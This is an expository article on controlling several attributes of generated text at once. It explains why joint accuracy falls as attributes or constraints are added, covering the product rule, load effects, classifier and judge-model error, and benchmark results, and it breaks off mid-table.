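# Controlling several attributes of generated text at once, and why accuracy falls as attributes are added

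## What it means to control several attributes of a text

Controllable text generation is the task of making a language model produce text with properties chosen in advance, such as a positive tone, a formal style or a particular subject. Models can usually produce any one of these. When a user asks for several at once, models are more likely to miss one, and they miss more as the number of requests grows. The problem persists in large commercial models. Vasileva (2026) found it in all 15 models tested in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. Researchers disagree about the cause.

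A hotel review might have to be positive, formal, mildly humorous and about the breakfast. One sentence that meets all four requirements is "The breakfast was exemplary, and I regret only that good manners limited me to three visits to the pastry table." Replacing "exemplary" with "awesome" would make the sentence less formal, and cutting the mention of the pastry table would remove the joke. If the hotel requires all four properties, a review with only three is a failure.

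### Attributes, degrees and constraints

An attribute is a property that someone wants the text to have. The hotel review has four: sentiment, formality, humour and topic. Each attribute takes a value, such as "positive" for sentiment here, and a combination is one value for every attribute. *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation* (Ficler and Goldberg, 2017) defines the task formally as generating a text compatible with one chosen value for each of k parameters, where each parameter has its own set of possible values. The paper uses sentences from film reviews, with six parameters. These are theme (five values), sentiment (three), length (four bands), and whether the sentence sounds professional, personal and descriptive (yes or no for each), which gives 480 combinations.

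A request for "mildly humorous" text specifies a degree of humour, which is hard to measure because humour has no unit. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0, where the attribute is absent, to 4, where it is as strong as possible. A model writes five versions of a text, one for each level. A judge model, which is a language model used to assess how strongly a text shows an attribute, then compares the versions in pairs and picks the funnier one each time. The score is the rank correlation between the requested order and the judge model's order, where 1 means the orders are identical and a value around 0 means they are unrelated. This score can show whether level 3 is funnier than level 2, but not whether a reader would call level 1 mild.

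Suppose the hotel also wants at most 60 words and no use of the word "nice". A program can check both, and requests of that kind are constraints. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) call control over them "hard" and control over sentiment, style or topic "soft". They count the organisation of a text into paragraphs and headings as hard, but *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) counts organisation as soft. A clearer test is whether a program can check the request, and Vasileva applies this test to 36 types of constraint. One prompt in that study asks for a short essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, with no word longer than eight letters and with "solar", "carbon" and "wind" included. The checking is strict, so a text of 48 words fails a request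 for 50.

Measuring control requires judging whether a text has each attribute, and those judgments can be wrong. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) tested three sentiment classifiers on Yelp reviews whose sentiment was already known, and they were right between 86% and 95% of the time. Some of the failures a study counts may therefore be errors in judging the text rather than in generating it.

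Researchers can avoid the difficulty by replacing the attribute with a rule they can check. Ficler and Goldberg counted a sentence as personal if it contained "I" or "my", and every sentence they requested in a personal voice met that rule. They had no such rule for professional style, so they showed people pairs of sentences, one professional and one not. The majority identified the professional sentence in 72% of pairs. The model may have been worse at professional style, but a pronoun is also much easier to produce and count than an impression of expertise. Readers therefore need to know which kind of request an accuracy figure describes in order to interpret it.

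### Five ways to impose one attribute

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text X is thus a product:

P(X) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

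Control adds a condition C, such as "formal", to every factor. A controller is whatever imposes this attribute. Its task is difficult because formality is a property of the finished review, but the controller has to act through the probabilities of the next token while the review is still being generated. There are five main kinds of controller.

An instruction states the attribute in the prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged. It becomes part of the text so far, and the later probabilities depend on it. Labroo and colleagues controlled degree in this way, with prompts that spelled out the level they wanted. When humour was the only request, Google's Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters reached rank correlations of about 0.95 in arguments, stories and descriptions of data, and Meta's 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reached 0.73 to 0.81. When clarity was the only request, Llama's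 correlation in arguments was −0.02, which means it had no control over clarity even without a second attribute.

A control code is a label included in the model's input throughout training. For *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text, putting a code for the source, such as Wikipedia or product reviews, in front of each sequence. Given the codes for a review with a rating of 5.0, the model wrote a review praising a hair product; with a rating of 1.0, it wrote one calling a purchase "a complete waste of money". The codes came from information already attached to the data, so nobody had to label anything by hand, but the developer has to choose the codes before an expensive training run. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model and continues its training only on texts that have the attribute, such as formal reviews. This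 changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and usually means storing another full copy of the model for each attribute.

A trained prefix avoids the need for a separate copy of the model for each attribute. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) puts a short series of vectors before the input. The model processes them as if they were tokens, although they correspond to no real words. Training changes only these vectors, which amounted to about 0.1% of the model's parameters in the paper's experiments. For sentiment, *Air-Decoding* (2023) trains one prefix on positive text and another on negative text, both for the same frozen GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019). A prefix can greatly improve control of a single attribute. In *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023), GPT-2 without control matched the requested sentiment 53% of the time, which is close to chance. An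 ordinary prefix raised this to 72%, and the best variant raised it to 89%.

A classifier can also intervene while the text is under way. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, start from Bayes' rule, which gives the following for a formal text:

P(next token | text so far, formal) ∝ P(formal | text so far + next token) × P(next token | text so far)

The language model supplies the last term and a small classifier supplies the one before it. For example, after "The breakfast was", the model might give "awesome" a probability of 0.6 and "exemplary" 0.1. If the classifier puts the chance of a formal review at 0.1 after "awesome" and 0.9 after "exemplary", the products are 0.06 and 0.09, so "exemplary" becomes the more likely word. Yang and Klein train the classifier on unfinished texts labeled with the attribute of the finished text, so it estimates how the text will turn out, which allows a kind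 of planning. In one test, the system had to complete a line of verse with a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables it could have produced "clear" immediately, but it produced "pretty" first, so "clear" fell on the tenth syllable.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) had used classifiers more invasively. At each token, its method, PPLM, calculates how the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) would have to change to raise the classifier's score, and shifts them in that direction. The user sets the strength of the shift, and a strength of zero leaves the model unchanged. Without a constraint, the shift soon makes the text unnatural, so PPLM also pulls the output back towards what the unmodified model would have produced.

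A steering vector is a fixed direction that the program adds to the activations, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A common way to find one for formality is to run formal and informal texts through the model, average the activations for each group and subtract the informal average from the formal one. A larger multiple of the vector should make the text more formal, and a negative multiple should make it less formal. Liang and colleagues regard such methods as especially suited to subtle adjustments of sentiment or style. PPLM recalculates its shift at every token, whereas a plain steering vector stays the same throughout the review, however formal the text has already become. Direct access to the activations is not necessarily an advantage. Labroo and colleagues chose to study instructions partly because earlier work had found them better than many methods of this type at controlling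 one attribute.

### From small networks to general-purpose models

Most early systems, from about 2017, were small networks trained to control attributes. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, controlled the sentiment and tense of short sentences. They knew of no dataset labelled for both, so they learned each attribute from a separate one. Ficler and Goldberg's six parameters date from the same year. Russo, Hollenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Control, Generate, Augment*, later controlled sentiment, tense and grammatical number in review sentences of at most 20 tokens. Two people read 120 of the sentences and found at least two of the three attributes correct in every one, and all three correct in 80%.

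GPT-2 wrote far better than the earlier small networks, but retraining a model of that size for each new attribute was costly, so from the end of 2019 researchers attached controllers to it instead. PPLM, FUDGE and the sentiment prefixes all date from this period. The period's published results call for some caution, because when Lorandi and Belz reran 12 systems with the same prompts and classifiers, the systems in most cases did worse than their developers had reported. Most of the 12 were built around GPT-2 or models of similar age.

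Instructing general-purpose models then became the usual method, since it requires no training and no access to the model's internals. At first, instructions were not clearly better than specialised controllers. In the same comparison, Llama 2 70B Chat (2023) produced the requested sentiment 91% of the time from a plain instruction, against 93% for the best specialised controller, and the requested topic 56% of the time, against 84%. Many methods for combining attributes date from the GPT-2 years, while the largest recent measurements test instructions. The evidence on why accuracy falls therefore often comes from a different kind of system than the evidence on how to improve it.

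People often want a text to have several attributes at once. In an example from Labroo and colleagues, someone using a writing tool may want an email to be slightly funnier and still moderately persuasive. A company that runs a customer-service assistant wants every reply to be positive and inoffensive, whatever else the customer asks for. A less visible use is generating synthetic data. Russo and colleagues generated sentences with known attributes to train classifiers, and the gain was often comparable to adding the same amount of real data. A missed attribute is especially harmful in this case because the sentence enters the training set with the wrong label.

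### Four candidate explanations

There are four explanations for the fall in accuracy, and more than one may be true of the same system. The simplest is accumulation. Every added request is another chance to fail, so fewer texts satisfy all of them even if no attribute affects another. Interference means that controlling one attribute weakens control of another although a text could have both, as when a request for persuasiveness makes a model worse at following the requested level of humour. Conflict means that no acceptable text could satisfy all the requests. Vasileva deliberately built clear cases of this, such as banning the letter "e" while requiring the word "telephone". The last explanation is missing combinations. A model's training data may include many formal reviews and many funny ones, but none that are both.

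## Joint accuracy, average accuracy and the product rule

Accumulation is the easiest of the four explanations to test because it predicts a number. If no attribute affects another, the success rates for each attribute determine how many texts should have all of them, and researchers can compare that number with a model's actual output. The comparison needs two measures of accuracy, and the same texts can score well on one and badly on the other.

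### Two ways to count successes

Suppose a model writes 100 hotel reviews that should all be positive and formal. Of these, 90 are positive, 80 are formal and 72 are both. Per-attribute accuracy is the average of the sentiment accuracy (90%) and the formality accuracy (80%), which is 85%. Joint accuracy is the share of reviews that are both positive and formal, which is 72%.

For n texts with k requested attributes, let aᵢⱼ be 1 if text i has attribute j and 0 if it does not. Then:

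Separate accuracy of attribute j: pⱼ = (a₁ⱼ + a₂ⱼ + … + aₙⱼ) / n

Per-attribute accuracy: A = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Joint accuracy: J = (1/n) × Σᵢ (aᵢ₁ × aᵢ₂ × … × aᵢₖ)

A text with nine of its ten requested attributes scores 0.9 on per-attribute accuracy and 0 on joint accuracy. A company that publishes texts automatically needs the joint figure. An editor who repairs each text by hand may find the per-attribute figure more useful, because it indicates how many repairs to expect. Published results for several attributes are typically averages. Lorandi and Belz object that an average doesn't show whether the attributes occur in the same text, and they count a text as a success only if it has all of them.

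### The product rule and its limits

The prediction for independent failures follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(positive and formal) = P(positive) × P(formal | positive)

If formality is as common among the positive reviews as among all reviews, the last term is 80%, and joint accuracy should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. A third attribute adds a third factor, provided that it is as common among the reviews that are positive and formal as among reviews in general. Continuing in this way gives the product rule:

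J = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Joint accuracy has limits even when failures are not independent. It cannot exceed the lowest separate accuracy: if only 80 reviews are formal, at most 80 can be formal and positive. The lower limit comes from counting failures. In the hotel example, 10 reviews are not positive and 20 are not formal. At most 30 reviews can therefore fail, which happens if no review fails twice, so at least 70 must succeed. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, and for k attributes they are:

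p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ − (k − 1) ≤ J ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₖ

When the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero.

With more attributes, the highest and lowest possible joint accuracy can be far apart. For example, if ten attributes are each present in 95 of 100 texts, the product rule gives a joint accuracy of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The actual figure is 95% if the same five texts lack all ten attributes, but 50% if the 50 failures fall in 50 different texts.

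Joint accuracy above the product means that failures tend to occur in the same texts, for example because the model sometimes ignores the whole request. Joint accuracy below the product means that texts with one attribute tend to lack another, possibly because of conflict or interference. The product has to be calculated from the separate accuracies, not from their average. With accuracies of 90% and 50%, the product is 45%, but squaring the average of 70% gives 49%.

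A study also needs enough failures for the comparison to be informative. Russo and colleagues tested 120 sentences, of which 80% had all three attributes and the rest had exactly two, so per-attribute accuracy was 93.3%. Joint accuracy was as low as it could be with that average, because no sentence missed more than one attribute. But the product rule predicts almost the same figure, about 81%. If failures were independent, only one or two sentences would be expected to miss two attributes, so finding none could easily be chance and is not good evidence of dependence.

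### Twelve older systems under the same conditions

Lorandi and Belz provide a much larger test. In September 2023 they searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on computational linguistics, and found 44 papers with systems for controlling sentiment, topic or the inclusion of keywords. Only ten of the systems had public code and trained models, and two of those used incompatible topics. They tested the remaining eight alongside two older methods that many papers had used for comparison and two general-purpose models, Llama 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct.

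Five of the 12 systems could control sentiment and topic together. Each received 7,231 openings from four datasets and continued every opening eight times, once for each pairing of a sentiment (positive or negative) with a topic (world news, sports, business, or science and technology). Lorandi and Belz repeated this with three random seeds. They weighted the datasets by size, so one set of 5,000 openings from web pages accounts for about 69% of each final score.

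Three classifiers judged the sentiment of each text and three others judged its topic, with the majority deciding each verdict. A text succeeded only if both verdicts matched the request. The table shows the results in percent, beside the product of the two separate accuracies. The general-purpose models received either an instruction alone or an instruction with two examples.

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Product | Joint accuracy observed |
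|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 55.5 | 53.9 |
| PPLM | 59.7 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 51.7 | 51.9 |
| Llama 2, instruction alone | 87.6 | 55.7 | 71.6 | 48.8 | 48.4 |
| Llama 2, two examples | 77.5 | 48.7 | 63.1 | 37.7 | 39.3 |
| Falcon, instruction alone | 67.9 | 40.7 | 54.3 | 27.6 | 29.3 |
| Falcon, two examples | 63.7 | 37.9 | 50.8 | 24.1 | 24.6 |
| Multi CTG | 50.1 | 24.9 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

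Joint accuracy was within two percentage points of the product in every row. This agreement was not mathematically guaranteed, since for Falcon with an instruction alone, the limits allowed any joint accuracy from 8.6% to 40.7%.

The match does not prove that failures were independent for each kind of request, because the figures pool easy and hard cases. Suppose half the openings are easy, with 90% accuracy on each of two attributes, and half are hard, with 50%. If failures are independent within each half, joint accuracy is 81% for the easy openings and 25% for the hard ones, or 53% overall. But the pooled accuracy for each attribute is 70%, which gives a product of only 49%. A mixture like this could explain why Llama 2's joint accuracy with two examples was slightly above the product, since it varied widely across datasets and seeds, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Pooling could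 also hide a small negative dependence between failures.

In Lorandi and Belz's table, Prior CTG, a prefix-based system built on GPT-2, has higher average and joint accuracy than PPLM, although they write that PPLM performed best. The order of the two means little because they did not do the same task. Prior CTG had all four topics, while PPLM had an equivalent only for science and technology, the topic on which every system scored highest when topic was the only attribute requested.

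Multi CTG, another prefix-based system, did no better than chance. A system that ignores the request will get one of two sentiments right half the time and one of four topics right a quarter of the time, for a joint accuracy of 12.5%. Its average accuracy will be 37.5%, which a reader could mistake for partial control. Scores this close to chance on both attributes suggest that the requests had no effect in this run, perhaps because of a fault in the set-up, so they are weak evidence of how well the method combines attributes.

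The product rule fails badly for another task in the same study, which required four given words, such as "microscope", "mass", "mineral" and "scientist", to appear in one text. With an instruction alone, Falcon included 48% of the words on average, counting other forms of the same word. If the words appeared independently, about 5% of its texts would contain all four and 93% would contain at least one. But 29% contained all four and only 64% contained any, so the words tended to appear together or not at all. One possible reason is that a text about a laboratory could naturally include all four words. Another is that Falcon sometimes ignored the instruction entirely.

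### Why the separate accuracies fall

Requests for different attributes could interfere with each other even if joint accuracy matched the product rule exactly. The separate accuracies in the table come from texts generated with two requests. If a request for positive sentiment makes a system worse at writing about sport, the product already includes the lower accuracy for sport, so the rule can still hold. Detecting this loss requires comparing these accuracies with those for texts generated with only one request.

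For Prior CTG the loss is large. By majority vote of three classifiers, its topic accuracy was 82.7% when topic was the only request (averaging the classifiers gives 84.3%) and 64.9% when the text also had to have a given sentiment. Sentiment accuracy fell from 92.4% to 85.5%. Such a decline in per-attribute accuracy as requests are added is a load effect. Under the product rule, the original accuracies would give a joint accuracy of 76.4%, and the lower ones give 55.5%. The observed joint accuracy was 53.9%. Of the 46-point shortfall from a perfect score, accumulation therefore accounts for about 24 points and the load effect for about 21.

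Llama 2 had almost no load effect. With an instruction alone, its sentiment accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.6% and its topic accuracy from 56.0% to 55.7% when both attributes were requested together. Multiplying the accuracies for single requests gives 49.9%, close to the observed joint accuracy of 48.4%. Joint accuracy was low mainly because Llama 2 often missed the requested topic even when topic was the only request. A better way of combining attributes would have raised its score very little, but could have raised Prior CTG's much more.

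The load effect in Prior CTG may come from the way this system combines sentiment and topic, so it does not establish that the two are hard to combine in general. Prior CTG took about 0.3 seconds per text for one attribute and 3.5 seconds for two, which indicates that it used a different procedure for two. Its texts also became more repetitive, which the accuracy figures do not measure. The share of distinct three-word sequences was 69% for sentiment alone and 77% for topic alone, but 36% for both together.

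The PPLM results show how a change of settings can be mistaken for an effect of adding a second attribute. Sentiment accuracy fell from 73.2% to 59.7% when topic was added, while topic accuracy rose from 65.3% to 86.6%. The request for sentiment is unlikely to have made the texts more on-topic. But PPLM also made larger changes to the model's activations in the combined runs, with a step size of 0.1 instead of the 0.03 it used for topic alone. This may have strengthened the topic at the expense of the sentiment.

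### Errors by classifiers

All these figures depend on classifiers, whose errors also compound as attributes are added. Suppose a model writes perfect texts and a separate classifier checks each attribute with 95% accuracy. If the classifiers err independently, measured joint accuracy is 95% for one attribute, 90% for two, 77% for five and 60% for ten. A model that independently gets each of ten attributes right 95% of the time would also score 60% under perfect measurement, so the joint score alone cannot distinguish classifier errors from model errors.

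Errors can also raise a score, because a classifier sometimes finds an attribute that is absent. Let s be the share of texts with the attribute that the classifier accepts, and c the share of texts without it that the classifier rejects. If the true accuracy is p, the measured accuracy m is:

m = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

When s and c are both 95%, a true accuracy of 80% is measured as 77%, and a true accuracy of 20% is measured as 23%. Solving the formula for the true accuracy gives the correction p = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1). This correction works only if s and c are known for the kind of text being tested.

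The two error rates can differ widely. One of the three sentiment classifiers that Lorandi and Belz used, a version of the language model DeBERTa, recognised only 73% of the positive reviews in the Yelp test, while its other scores imply that it recognised more than 98% of the negative ones. With this classifier, a system that wrote flawless reviews of the same kind would score much higher on negative reviews than on positive ones.

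A classifier that does well on a standard test may still be unreliable on generated text. The three topic classifiers were between 93.8% and 94.8% accurate on news articles, but their results differed widely on texts from systems asked to control only topic. A classifier based on BERT, another language model, put PPLM at 65.9% and Llama 2 with an instruction alone at 59.9%, a gap of 6 points. The DeBERTa classifier put them at 81.9% and 47.6%, a gap of 34 points. Generated stories and web text differ from the news articles used to train the classifiers, and this difference seems to have affected each classifier differently.

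Taking a majority vote among classifiers helps if they make different mistakes. With three classifiers that are each 95% accurate and make independent errors, the majority would be right 99.3% of the time, and texts that correctly expressed all five requested attributes would score 96% instead of 77%. But two classifiers that make the same mistake will outvote a third that is right. Lorandi and Belz found that DeBERTa agreed least with the other two classifiers for both attributes, so the vote mostly reflected the other two. They therefore preferred to average the classifiers when only one attribute was requested, although they used the vote for joint accuracy. The choice can change a ranking. GeDi, which controls one attribute at a time, ranked third for sentiment by the average (91.2%) and first by the vote (97.4%).

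Published scores from different papers are hard to compare, partly because measurement is difficult. Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their single-attribute scores with the original ones, each of which relied on a different classifier. The correlation between old and new scores was only 0.31 and was not statistically significant.

That correlation exaggerates the problem because it depends heavily on one system. DExperts fell from 95.4% in its original paper to 50.5% in the re-run, which is about the accuracy of random guessing between two sentiments. It steers a model by adding the next-word scores of a second model trained on text with the attribute and subtracting those of a third trained on text without it. A coefficient called alpha sets the strength of this control, as Labroo and colleagues explain. The settings that Lorandi and Belz list for DExperts include an alpha of 0.0,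 which would switch the control off. Without DExperts, the correlation over the remaining seven pairs is about 0.74. Large differences still remain. CAT-PAW, another system for controlling single attributes, scored 49.1% for topic in its original paper and 76.5% in the re-run.

### Judge models and several attributes at once

Sentiment and topic have large labelled datasets for training and testing classifiers. Humour and persuasiveness have fewer, so recent studies often rely on judge models, and there can be little evidence that these judges are accurate. Labroo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and checked it with three people, who each saw six of its rankings and said whether they agreed. The judge scored 14 out of a possible 18. Seeing the judge's ranking first may have made the participants more likely to agree, and all the rankings were of texts with a single requested attribute.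 The check therefore does not show how well GPT-4.1 can judge persuasiveness in a text that is also meant to be funny.

A judge can be consistent without being correct, and its consistency varies from one attribute to another. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to measure how consistent such judges are. On dialogue, it reports reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.87 for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, where 1 is perfect. More detailed instructions tended to make verdicts more stable when the wording of the prompt changed. Moving from a five-point to a seven-point scale brought no consistent gain, so a finer scale for humour would not necessarily measure it more precisely.

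Agreement between judges can also mislead when nearly every text passes. Two judges that each pass 95% of texts at random will give the same verdict on 90.5% of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports real cases in which judges often gave the same verdict, although their agreement, corrected for chance, was near zero or negative. The judges seemed better at assessing clear surface signals than properties that depend on context, and using several of them did not guarantee reliable results.

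Scoring several attributes in a single pass can also bias a judge. A person's good opinion of one quality can spread to their ratings of others, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this effect as a reason to have judges assess one criterion at a time in its main experiments. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges that handle both images and text, similarly found that a judge comparing two responses on all criteria at once was more likely to prefer the same response on every criterion, although the prompt told it to treat each one separately. Such a halo would push measured joint accuracy above the product rule, even if the model that wrote the texts had failed independently on each attribute, because the judge would tend to pass or fail each text as a whole.

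*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It compares a judge's verdict on a criterion assessed alone with the same judge's verdict when it assesses up to ten criteria together. On medical conversations, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, gave the same verdict 88.7% of the time, but all its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. The product rule predicts about this figure, since 0.887¹⁰ is 30% and conversations with fewer than ten criteria raise it. Random variation was not the main cause of the mismatches, because the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated an assessment with a different random seed.

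The discrepancies grew with the number of criteria. On a scale of 0 to 4 for answers to scientific questions, Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points when it assessed two criteria together and 0.36 when it assessed eight. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also altered the verdicts. In one example, a smaller Qwen model scored an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it judged them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support when it judged them together.

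These shifts did not clearly make the judges less accurate. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 83.0% of the medical criteria when judging them separately and on 81.5% when judging them together. Two smaller models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more when judging the criteria together. GPT-4.1 is itself a judge model, so we can't tell from this comparison which verdicts were right. Additional training reduced the inconsistency in many cases. After Qwen3-8B was trained to reproduce its own separate verdicts, it was fully consistent on 59% of the scientific answers, up from 22%. The same training did not help Qwen3-32B on the medical conversations.

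The inconsistency complicates any measurement of the load effect. A fixed rate of classifier error lowers joint accuracy as attributes are added, but doesn't change per-attribute accuracy. If a judge assesses one attribute after a single request and ten after ten requests, however, its judgments may change as well as the texts, and either change could lower per-attribute accuracy. Labroo and colleagues avoided this by asking GPT-4.1 about one attribute at a time, even for texts with two. They had it compare texts in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, because ranking all five versions at once had gone badly in a trial with other judges. When the texts varied only in humour, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model put the first text it saw in last place 67% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

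## How joint accuracy falls as requests are added

The accumulation argument has three premises. A request can fail even when it is the only one. Failures are nearly independent, so the product rule applies. And the separate success rates stay the same however many requests the prompt contains. If each request succeeds with probability p, joint accuracy for k requests is then:

J(k) = pᵏ

Every added request multiplies joint accuracy by p, which makes the fall geometric.

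Experiments can check each premise separately. The third is false if there is a load effect, and joint accuracy then falls faster. Suppose a single request succeeds with probability a, and each further request multiplies the success rate of all of them by r. Joint accuracy becomes:

J(k) = (a × rᵏ⁻¹)ᵏ

The factor r now appears k × (k − 1) times in the product, so even a small load effect can lower joint accuracy substantially. With a at 95% and r at 99%, joint accuracy for ten requests is 24%, compared with 60% from accumulation alone.

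### Tests with up to twelve constraints

Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a benchmark Vasileva published in August 2026, combines 1 to 12 of its 36 constraint types in each prompt. A compatibility check discards combinations that no text could satisfy, except in the deliberately impossible prompts. Each of the 15 models received more than 4,000 prompts.

Accuracy on individual constraints fell gradually. Averaged over the models, it followed the curve 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹ for prompts with k constraints, so each added constraint lowered it by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to the results for one to eight constraints, and it predicted those for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. Joint accuracy fell much faster, from 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

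GPT-5.5 was the strongest model, and its joint accuracy dropped below 50% at seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus dropped below 50% at six and Gemini 3.1 Pro at four. The other 12 models did so at three or fewer, and Kimi K2.6 failed more than half of the prompts that had only one constraint. The table gives per-constraint accuracy in percent for six of the models.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Joint accuracy below 50% at |
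|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 11.8 | 1 |

Models that scored high on single constraints did not always decline slowly. Gemini 3.1 Pro started well ahead of Llama 3.1 405B but had fallen behind it by the time there were eight constraints. Five of the 15 models, including Claude 4.7 Opus, were slightly more accurate per constraint with two constraints than with one.

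### Why the average predicts too little

Averaged over models, per-constraint accuracy with eight constraints was 40.7%. If every model met every constraint at that rate, and failures were independent, joint accuracy would be 0.407⁸, which is less than 0.1%. The observed joint accuracy was 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

Much of the gap comes from averaging over unlike models. If one model meets 90% of constraints and another meets 10%, their average is 50%, and 0.5⁴ is 6%. But if four constraints are independent, the better model meets all four 66% of the time and the worse one almost never does, so their mean joint accuracy is 33%. The same happens with the 15 real models. Raising each model's own accuracy at eight constraints to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that. This mixture also helps explain why the average joint accuracy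 fell by a fairly steady 31% with each added constraint, although a load effect should make the curve steeper. Weak models reach zero early, after which the average mostly reflects the strong ones.

Differences between constraints can have the same effect only if easy constraints tend to appear together. Suppose half of all constraints have a success rate of 90% and half have 10%. If each prompt draws two at random, average joint accuracy is 25%, as the overall average of 50% predicts. If easy constraints appear only with easy ones and hard with hard, it is 41%. Vasileva's compatibility check discards about 82% of sets of eight, so the remaining sets are not purely random draws and could group constraints of similar difficulty.

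The last possibility is that failures really do coincide. Vasileva measured this with the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. Over 601 pairs of constraints, comparing only prompts with the same number of constraints, the mean was +0.067, and just over half of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The correlation was highest for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an exact sentence count had a correlation of 0.50 with an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, because a text with one sentence too many fails both.

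With two constraints and success rates of 40.7%, a correlation of 0.067 raises joint accuracy only from 16.6% to 18.2%. The correlation matters more with eight constraints, where joint accuracy rises from 0.08% to 0.48% under the beta-binomial model, a standard model in which every pair of outcomes has the same correlation. Doing this calculation for each of the 15 models and averaging gives about 2.7%, still less than half of the observed figure.

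Failures of the whole response probably account for part of the rest. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to attempt about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and a refusal misses most constraints at once. Some models used up their output allowance on reasoning or left out the tags meant to mark the answer. Vasileva took the median correlation across models for each pair of constraints, which would hide a strong dependence found in only a few models. The evidence therefore supports near-independence for a typical pair of constraints in a typical model, but it doesn't justify predicting joint accuracy by raising the overall average accuracy to the power of the number of constraints.

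Vasileva's own comparison with independence has a different problem, which is that the prediction used each constraint's average accuracy over all prompts, including those with many constraints, where it failed more often. For prompts with a single constraint, joint accuracy exceeded the prediction by 26 percentage points. A correct prediction would leave no gap there, because joint and separate accuracy are the same when there is only one constraint. Vasileva therefore treats the excess as an artefact of base rates.

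Prompts from real applications vary even more than those in the benchmark. For *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 707 prompts for 50 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web search. The prompts averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. OpenAI's o1-mini met 59.8% of the constraints, the highest share of any model tested, and met all of them in 26.9% of prompts. If every prompt had twelve constraints and the model had a 59.8% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all twelve in only 0.2% of prompts. But the number of constraints varies between prompts, and Qi and colleagues didn't count conditional constraints whose condition never arose. A model can often meet every constraint in a short prompt with easy constraints, even if failures are independent.

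### Separating accumulation from the load effect

GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met 98.4% of constraints that appeared alone. At that rate, accumulation would not bring its joint accuracy below 50% until there were 43 constraints. Its joint accuracy actually fell below 50% at seven, when it was meeting only 83.8% of individual constraints, so most of the loss came from the load effect. The load effect hardly mattered at first for Llama 3.1 405B, a weaker model. It met only 62.4% of constraints that appeared alone, and at that rate accumulation alone brings joint accuracy down to 39% with two independent constraints.

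Vasileva concludes that the collapse in joint accuracy requires no interference, because multiplying many numbers slightly below one is enough to produce it. But this does not explain why per-constraint accuracy fell. The weak correlations count against strong interference between particular pairs of constraints, but each extra constraint could still make all the others a little harder to satisfy.

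*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects most clearly. The study gave six models the same 216 writing tasks with between one and ten compatible instructions, and a program checked the results. Joint accuracy for ten instructions was then predicted by multiplying the success rates of the individual instructions. When those rates came from prompts with a single instruction, the prediction was off by an average of 34 percentage points. When they came from prompts that included the nine other instructions, it was off by an average of 2 points. Failures were therefore close to independent, but the success rates of individual instructions changed as others were added.

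The averages for individual models show the same pattern. All figures in the table below are percentages, and each prediction is the average accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Accuracy, 1 instruction | Accuracy, 10 instructions | Joint accuracy predicted without load effect | Predicted with load effect | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100 | 98 | 100 | 82 | 78 |
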